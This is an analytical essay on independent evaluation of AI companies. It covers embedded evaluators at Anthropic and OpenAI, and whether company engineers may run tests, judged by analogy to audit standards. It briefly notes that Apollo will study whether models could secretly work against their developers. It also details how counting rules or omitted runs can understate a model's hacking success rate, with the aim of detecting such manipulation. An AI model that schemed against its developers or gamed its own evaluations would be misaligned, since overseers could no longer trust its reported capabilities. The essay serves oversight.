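Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and was already running a joint business group with Accenture.

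On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had moved into its offices, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. They have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk evaluators. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague. They can't see customer data or privileged exchanges with lawyers, and generally can't see the design of the models, though Anthropic may share design details in important cases.

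METR can extract much of its data itself, without waiting for an Anthropic employee to compile it. It may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly if it finds the redactions excessive. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that Anthropic invited METR, whereas a regulator sends its own examiners.

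These terms followed a dispute over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods and conclusions. It reserves the right to approve reports from new firms.

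### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it promised them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the staff responsible. Extracts in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* show that the terms differ considerably.

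Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months to examine whether its models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Apollo will run its own tests on models and training data that OpenAI selects, and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind and set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than what METR proposed. According to Mother Jones, METR recommended in October that evaluators ideally get the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions.

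The other two agreements show how loosely companies use the word "embedded". Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests, so it will mainly review the company's work. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. That is close to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation. Similarly, a bookkeeper whom the retailer hires for a month comes from outside and works in its offices, but she isn't auditing it.

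Critics doubt that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. thezvi points out that the assessors won't have access to the company's internal messages on Slack, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI often approves the teams' members and chooses which employees they may speak to. These are fair criticisms of agreements that OpenAI presents as independent assessment, although Apollo should still learn more from four months inside the company than it would from a few days of remote testing.

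Apollo's agreement with OpenAI also bars it from publishing anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. An employee's account therefore gives Apollo a lead to follow, whereas an internal auditor's working papers go straight into the external auditor's file as evidence.

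Employees may also hesitate to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had breached its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and OpenAI disputes this.

### No clear case of borrowed staff

The following table divides the main engagements into tasks. The last two had only just begun in November 2026, so their rows show what the parties agreed.

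| Engagement | Who chose the tests or questions | Who ran the tests or analysis | Who extracted the data | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports | Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR reviewing | Anthropic | METR wrote the reviews |
| Frontier Risk Report | METR | METR | The four companies supplied internal data | METR, but companies approved the use of private information |
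| Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI and the investigators, by agreement | The investigators, with AI agents | OpenAI's staff | The investigators, but OpenAI could redact |
| METR's team at Anthropic | METR | METR | METR, through internal tools | METR, with redactions in fixed categories |
| Apollo's team at OpenAI | Apollo, within an agreed scope | Apollo | OpenAI selects models and data | Apollo, with redactions and limits on staff accounts |

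None of these is clearly a case of a company's employees carrying out part of an outside evaluation under the evaluator's direction. The Hugging Face investigation might be one. According to thezvi, the three employees whom OpenAI later dismissed had been closely involved with that report, but they may only have answered questions and compiled data.

Evaluators may have little need for borrowed staff. An audit firm that is short of people on the night of a stock count still has to find someone to stand in each shop, but an evaluator with access to a model can run 200 tasks from one computer and have software sort the results. Evaluators lack permission to see something more often than they lack staff, and a company can give that permission without lending an engineer.

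Evaluators could need more help from company staff as they start working inside AI companies. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a six-person team will spend most of its time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. He works for a vendor, but his estimate is plausible. Such a team might well ask a company engineer to run a test, particularly one that depends on a model design the team isn't allowed to see.

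To protect trade secrets, the companies have also considered having employees watch embedded teams as they work, a person familiar with the talks told Reuters. That would reverse the arrangement in direct assistance, where the external auditor supervises the client's internal auditors.

If an evaluator used an AI company's staff, readers of its report might not find out. OpenAI wants evaluation reports to describe the tasks, the harness, the computing budget and the checks for misleading results, but its list doesn't include who did each part of the work. ISA 610 at least requires external auditors to document in their own files any such help from a client's internal auditors.

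## Whether borrowed AI company staff would raise the same concerns

Suppose an AI company has trained a new model but not released it. The company has promised to add extra security before release if the model can break into a protected computer system in at least 20% of attempts. An outside evaluator builds a practice target, a copy of a small online shop with a flaw in its software, and hides a secret code on the server. An attempt succeeds if the model retrieves the code. The evaluator wants to run 200 attempts because the same model may fail at one and succeed at the next.

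The company won't let outsiders operate the model, so the evaluator asks to borrow Nadia, the engineer from the earlier example, and two of her colleagues. They would run the 200 attempts on the evaluator's instructions, much as Farid matched invoices on the audit firm's instructions. No published evaluation clearly worked this way, so the audit rules apply here only by analogy.

### Which steps the engineers could do

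Under ISA 610, internal auditors may not make significant judgements, and in higher-risk areas they may do only tasks that need limited judgement. A model's ability to attack computers is plainly a higher-risk area. On that basis, the work would divide as follows:

| Step | Could the engineers do it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the prompts, the model's tools and the computing budget | No, but they may advise | These choices can decide the success rate |
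| Start the attempts from the evaluator's script | Yes | Limited judgement |
| Restart an attempt after a technical fault | Only under a written rule | People can disagree about what counts as a fault |
| Retrieve the logs | Yes, if they hand over all of them | Selecting logs would take judgement |
| Exclude failed runs | No | Exclusions change the success rate |
| Score attempts that return the secret code | Yes, but a program can do it | A matter of fact |
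| Score unclear results | No | More than limited judgement |
| Conclude whether the model is dangerous | No | Significant judgement |

An attempt can go wrong from the start, because the company's servers might run a compressed or badly configured copy of the model that performs worse than the original. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, warns evaluators about this and advises them to record the model version, the settings and the version of the test code. The evaluator's script could collect most of this automatically, so Nadia wouldn't have to decide what to write down.

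Exclusions and unclear results need more care than they might seem to. Suppose the 200 attempts produce 34 clear successes and 136 clear failures. Another 18 attempts crash, and in the remaining 12 the model gets into the server but stops before it reads the code. The success rate then depends on how someone counts those last 30 attempts:

| | Unclear results count as failures | Unclear results count as successes |
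|---|---|---|
| Crashes count as failures | 17% | 23% |
| Crashes don't count at all | 19% | 25% |

The company has to add security under the two counts on the right but not under the two on the left. A reasonable person could defend any of the four, so Nadia could help her employer without falsifying anything. She might sincerely believe that a model which never read the code had failed.

The evaluator can prevent this by fixing the counting rules before the first attempt. Researchers call this preregistration, and the network considers it best practice. The network also advises evaluators to test prompts and settings on different tasks from the ones that produce the final result. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for adjustment and 20–30% for the result. The evaluator could give Nadia several practice servers with other flaws while she gets the software working,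 and hand over the real target only for the 200 attempts. She should also record every setting she tried and dropped.

### What the evaluator should rerun

An audit manager who doubts one of Farid's ticks can look at the delivery note, which does not change. Rerunning attempt 57 is less informative because a model's output can vary even when the operator has turned off the deliberate randomness, so the rerun may fail although the original succeeded. Reruns can test the overall success rate, but the evaluator has to read the log of attempt 57 to find out whether Nadia scored it correctly.

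The evaluator should read the logs of all 18 crashes and all 12 unclear results, plus a good sample of the 136 failures. The company would like to see failures, so a biased helper's mistakes are most likely to be among them. The International Network also recommends reading failed runs, because they reveal faults such as misunderstood instructions. If a model failed because it couldn't find its tools, the run doesn't show that it is unable to hack the shop.

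Missing runs are harder to detect. If the engineers ran 230 attempts and left out 30 successes, all 200 logs in the evaluator's file would be genuine. The retailer's auditor dealt with a similar problem by picking goods from the shelf and looking for them in the records. The evaluator could compare the list of attempts with the company's records of computer use. Those records also belong to the company, but altering them would take more deliberate dishonesty than leaving out some logs.

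Suppose the evaluator also gets permission to run 40 attempts itself, with its own prompts and tools. If the model's true success rate under that set-up is 20%, the evaluator should see about eight successes. If the engineers had reported 10%, there is only about an 8% chance that the evaluator would see four or fewer successes and find nothing odd. If they had reported 16%, there is about a 29% chance that it would see six or fewer, and even eight successes would be weak evidence of a problem. Forty reruns can expose a reported rate that is half the true one, but they are too few to expose a small distortion, even though a small distortion can matter near a 20% limit. The evaluator also has to vary the set-up, since repeating a weak one would only reproduce the low score.

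A more basic difficulty is that borrowed staff are most useful when the evaluator has little access to the model, which also makes their work hard to check. The evaluator borrowed Nadia because the company wouldn't let it operate the model, and an evaluator that can't run 200 attempts usually can't run 40 either. It could sit beside her while she runs them, or ask for access for a single day. If the company refuses both, the evaluator has only logs that the company's own systems produced.

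This affects whether the evaluation would count as independent at all. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) includes in its definition of independent evaluation the ability to run and repeat tests and the freedom to judge and publish the results. Among the twelve African evaluation projects it studied, those that designed an evaluation but didn't control the computers, funding or model access it depended on never achieved more than partial independence. None of this concerned borrowed staff, but the evaluator in the example is in a similar position, because it designed the test and somebody else controls the model.

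### Pay, safeguards and fear of the employer

Nadia probably has more money at stake than Farid. AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, and a bad result can delay a product. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing that could be the largest ever. One missing oven on an invoice would hardly affect Farid's bonus, but if Nadia held shares worth $2 million and a delayed release cut their value by 3%, she would lose $60,000.

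The audit rules wouldn't necessarily exclude an engineer who owns shares in her employer, because an ordinary grant of shares might fall within ISA 610's exception for normal pay. That exception would be hard to defend if her shares were worth several years' salary. An evaluator that borrowed staff should at least ask what they own in the company and when they can sell it.

The self-review threat depends on what the test measures. Suppose Nadia's team trained the model to refuse requests to hack. If the evaluator tests the model with those safeguards on, every successful hack exposes a fault in her team's work, and a rule like the one for internal auditors would keep her off the test. If the company switches the safeguards off to measure how dangerous the model can be, a successful hack reveals little about her work.

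A broad version of that rule would exclude almost everyone with the right skills, because much of an AI company's technical staff may have worked on the same model. A narrow version would exclude only the people who built the safeguard being tested. The same choice arose over how far internal audit's earlier reports should disqualify Farid, but a broad rule would leave the evaluator with fewer people to choose from at an AI company.

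OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three employees is a recent example of why staff might fear their employer. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote afterwards that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties, CNBC reported. This is one side of the dispute, but even without knowing who is right, an engineer could conclude that helping an evaluator too eagerly could get her fired.

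OpenAI said the employees had broken its rules on sensitive company information, which Nadia would also handle. A promise by the company not to intervene, like the one ISA 610 requires, wouldn't specify what she may show the evaluator, so she would also need a written list and a promise that the company won't punish her for following it. Nadia may find another employer more easily than Farid because her skills are scarce, but leaving could mean giving up shares she hasn't yet earned.

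Familiarity with colleagues is probably much the same problem in AI evaluation as in auditing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotating outside evaluators so that they don't grow too close to a company over repeated engagements. Rotation does little about a borrowed employee's familiarity, because she works with the same colleagues whichever evaluator she helps.

She could also be biased in the opposite direction. A safety researcher who thinks her employer is releasing models too quickly might score all 12 unclear results as successes. Evaluators should guard against both biases by not letting anyone employed by the company do the scoring.

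### Whether a safety researcher is like an internal auditor

Only members of the client's internal audit function may provide direct assistance, and the IESBA refused to extend it to other employees who do similar checks. An engineer who trains models is further from internal audit than a finance manager who checks reconciliations. Borrowing the engineer would therefore breach ISA 610 itself, as well as the stricter rules in Britain and Australia.

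A safety researcher who designs the model's safeguards and reports to the executive who decides on its release is more like Owen, who had recently worked in credit control, than like Farid. She looks like a better candidate because her job is to find problems, but however committed she is to safety, she would still be testing her own work. Her commitment may even make her more attached to a safeguard she believes in.

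The "internal assessors" that the Frontier Model Forum describes come closer, because they are separate from the teams that run the company's own tests, but that separation doesn't mean they report to the board. An AI company could set up a small department that reports to a committee of outside directors, takes no part in training models or building safeguards, and receives no pay that depends on the share price. An evaluator could then borrow its staff with roughly the confidence an audit firm has in a good internal audit department. The British and Australian objection would remain, because the staff would still work for the company.

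The contrast between borrowed staff and the evaluator's own staff is less clear than in auditing. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a critical review of evaluators' conflict-of-interest rules, found that METR's assessment of Anthropic before its listing included an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic. Another METR employee had left OpenAI before he contributed to the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes a wider movement of people between AI companies, evaluators and the charities that fund them.

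A defender of borrowing could fairly ask why Nadia's employment should disqualify her if a job candidate may work on the evaluation. The two positions differ in degree, because the candidate risks an offer while Nadia risks her current income and perhaps her shares. The comparison is a better argument for stricter rules on evaluators than for borrowing staff. Bak-Coleman points out that the journal PNAS, for example, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

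### Where AI testing differs from auditing

The best argument for borrowing staff is that outsiders may test a model badly and judge it safer than it is. Suppose the evaluator, working alone with clumsy prompts, finds a success rate of 8%. The company releases the model without extra security, and criminals who spend months improving their prompts then succeed 30% of the time. Nadia may already know which tools the model handles well and how to keep it from stopping halfway. The network's guidance also treats poor preparation as a serious source of error, since a model tested under default settings may not show what it can do.

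Nadia knows best how to get a high score, but she works for the company that wants a low one. The evaluator can partly get round this by first running the test with its own best set-up, then inviting Nadia to beat the score, and reporting the higher of the two. Her knowledge can then only count against her employer, and if she makes no effort, the evaluator is no worse off than if it had worked alone. The evaluator needs enough access to run the first test itself. The method also suits tests of dangerous abilities better than tests of ordinary behaviour, where the highest score isn't what the evaluator wants to know.

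Secrecy and scarce skills are also reasons to borrow a company's staff, but both problems can be handled in other ways. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular outside audits of AI companies, in which part of the audit team would see the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement. An auditor that lacks expertise can hire a subcontractor or work with other auditors. Either arrangement would let the evaluator keep Nadia out of the test, if the company agreed.

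Unlike many audit clients, an AI company may be able to refuse to be tested. Many companies must have an audit by law, so if direct assistance is banned, the audit firm has to find other staff. If an AI company's participation is voluntary, a ban on borrowed staff could mean that no test takes place. But a company that knows this can also offer its own staff instead of access it could safely give, much as a client might offer internal auditors to reduce the audit fee.

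However, nobody exercises professional discipline over Nadia, whereas Farid belongs to an occupation with its own standards, and a regulator can inspect the audit firm that uses him. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a proposal to accredit and fund evaluators, argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they select. That is too strong for released models, some of which METR has tested on its own initiative, but it does apply to unreleased ones, where the company decides who gets access. Brundage and colleagues also want an accreditation programme, and a body modelled on the PCAOB to oversee auditors.

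AI evaluation also has few agreed procedures. An audit firm can tell Farid to perform test counts that any auditor would recognise. The network's guidance gives evaluators a useful common method for tests that software scores automatically, but it doesn't cover how to interpret the results. It also doesn't fully cover tests of agents, although it says many of its practices apply to them. The 200 hacking attempts are a test of an agent, so the evaluator would have to write much of Nadia's procedure itself, and outsiders could not easily tell whether she had followed good practice.

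Small choices probably also matter more in an AI evaluation than in a financial audit. A wrong tick on one invoice altered one balance in the wholesaler's audit, but a slightly shorter time limit could lower the result of all 200 attempts. The table of success rates shows how much can depend on 30 awkward runs, even when the prompts stay the same. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluations, told NPR that results vary for more reasons as evaluators move from testing a model alone to testing whole systems and groups of agents.

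A borrowed engineer also learns what is in the test. If the company later trains a model on similar servers, the next score will overstate what the model can do on unfamiliar ones. The company may also train the model to refuse this task and little else. The network advises keeping test questions or answers private for a related reason. Checking the wholesaler's invoices doesn't carry this risk, because accounts can't be trained on the auditor's methods. A confidentiality agreement would help, but the company may still see the test when it runs on the company's computers.

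### Independence standards and audit laws

Few current texts on AI evaluation address borrowed staff directly. Every conclusion below about Nadia is therefore an inference from their statements on independence.

The most relevant standard is AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations. According to Adan and colleagues' summary, the evaluator needs adequate access, computing power and time, and must control the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. As Bak-Coleman quotes it, AEF-1 also rules out organisational or financial control of the evaluator by the company. Evaluators must disclose potential conflicts, and a checklist covers whether any "evaluation staff" also work for the company or a direct competitor.

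Nadia works for the company, so the answer would be yes if she counts as evaluation staff. A similar question is whether an internal auditor belongs to the engagement team. The sensible reading is that Nadia counts as staff, because she would help carry out the evaluation. AEF-1 would then require the evaluator to disclose her part, but the quoted provisions don't appear to forbid it. If she also chose the prompts or scored the unclear results, the evaluator would have trouble showing that it controlled its methods.

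The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) sets further conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. The companies should not own or govern these evaluators, have other significant business with them, or pay them according to their findings. Accenture might find the condition on other business difficult to meet, since it already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. The letter also encourages evaluators to report where they disagree with the company's employees. That is harder if the employees produced the evaluators' results, because Nadia would have contributed to both of the views being compared.

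Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of financial relationships and for waiting periods when people move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. If a former employee has to wait before joining an audit, a current employee can hardly serve as an auditor. They also want auditors to define their own measures of success, not just check the company's. They think auditors need access to staff for interviews, which fits with employees supplying information to the audit.

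Their proposal grades audits on four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them, and at the highest they can rule out serious deception by the company. The first level corresponds to the best current practice, and the top two aren't yet feasible. An evaluation in which Nadia ran every attempt would probably belong near the bottom, because an auditor couldn't rule out deception if it had no way to tell whether she had handed over all the runs.

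The network's guidance has no rule on independence or on help from company staff. The guidance is meant for outside evaluators and for organisations that assess models for governments and businesses, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). Its advice on complete logs and discarded settings would make work by borrowed staff easier to check, but an evaluator could follow all of it and still have the company's engineers run the whole test.

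*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), is slightly more specific. Its minimum for evaluators includes flagging potential conflicts of interest in both producing and reporting results. Nadia helps produce the results, so an evaluator that followed this advice would mention her.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible, as the International Network notes. A result that only three company engineers can obtain would not fit that requirement well. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence, so the Commission's AI Office evidently thinks both need further definition.

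California has gone furthest towards making AI evaluation a regulated profession. In September 2026 the governor signed SB 813, which provides for standards for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405, which creates a registry of evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that he also asked a group of experts to consider whether evaluators should have to work inside the most advanced AI companies, and whether the state should define an adequate audit. Their advice was due in November. A rule on borrowed staff would fit naturally in such a definition. So far, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has publicly raised concerns about evaluators' contracts with the companies they assess.

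### A ban, limits or disclosure

Under a ban, Nadia could still set up access, export data and answer questions, but she could not run any of the 200 attempts for the evaluator. The rule would be easy for readers to understand, and it would give companies a reason to open their systems to outsiders. METR's team at Anthropic shows that at least one company is willing to do this. But evaluators would need more engineers of their own. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments, which could cover some of that cost without tying an evaluator's income to one company.

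A ban on borrowed staff has a drawback if the company still refuses access. The company could run 200 attempts as its own test, with its own prompts and counting rules, and send the evaluator a report to review. The ban wouldn't cover this, just as the British and Australian bans don't cover internal auditors' completed work. The same three engineers would have run the attempts, but the evaluator would have lost control over the design.

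Limits modelled on ISA 610 would let the evaluator keep that control. The evaluator would ask the engineers about their shares and earlier work, exclude anyone who built the safeguard under test, and restrict the rest to starting attempts and retrieving logs. The company would promise in writing not to interfere or retaliate. Nadia could still explain which tools suit the model, but the evaluator would choose them. Bak-Coleman notes a similar division of work on guideline panels at two American heart associations, where a member with a relevant company tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

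ISA 610 also requires the external auditor to be sufficiently involved in the audit, and an evaluator would struggle to meet this requirement if company staff ran all 200 attempts. A better division might be 150 for the engineers and 50 for the evaluator. The limits would also take a lot of work to apply, because an evaluator with six people would have to question and watch the engineers and read a great many logs. No inspector would check afterwards whether it had done so. If the evaluator accepted staff only from an equivalent of internal audit, most companies would have nobody suitable to lend.

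Under the third policy, the evaluator could use Nadia however it liked but would have to disclose it. Its report might state that three company engineers ran 160 attempts, that the evaluator ran 40 with its own prompts, and that the two success rates were 16% and 25%. A specialist would learn a good deal from those figures. Governments and other researchers, who read such reports closely, can probably use them better than most shareholders could use a similar note in an audit report. Disclosure would also show how often evaluators borrow staff, which nobody knows now.

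However, disclosure doesn't show whether runs are missing, and newspapers may report the 16% without mentioning who produced it. An evaluator might also treat a disclosed conflict as dealt with. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that excessive company control over evaluators' notes and records could undermine an assessment's independence or credibility. If the company held the only complete set of logs, a line about Nadia in the report wouldn't fix that problem.

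Disclosure takes so little effort that it makes sense alongside either of the other policies. Choosing between a ban and limits is harder, and depends mainly on whether the evaluator can operate the model. If it can, it needs Nadia for little except advising on the set-up or trying to beat its score. If it can operate the model for only a day, limits are reasonable, because it can use the day for its own 40 or 50 attempts. If it can't operate the model, it has no independent check on her work. It could still design the test and read the logs, but it should then publish the result as a company test that it designed and reviewed, not as an independent evaluation.
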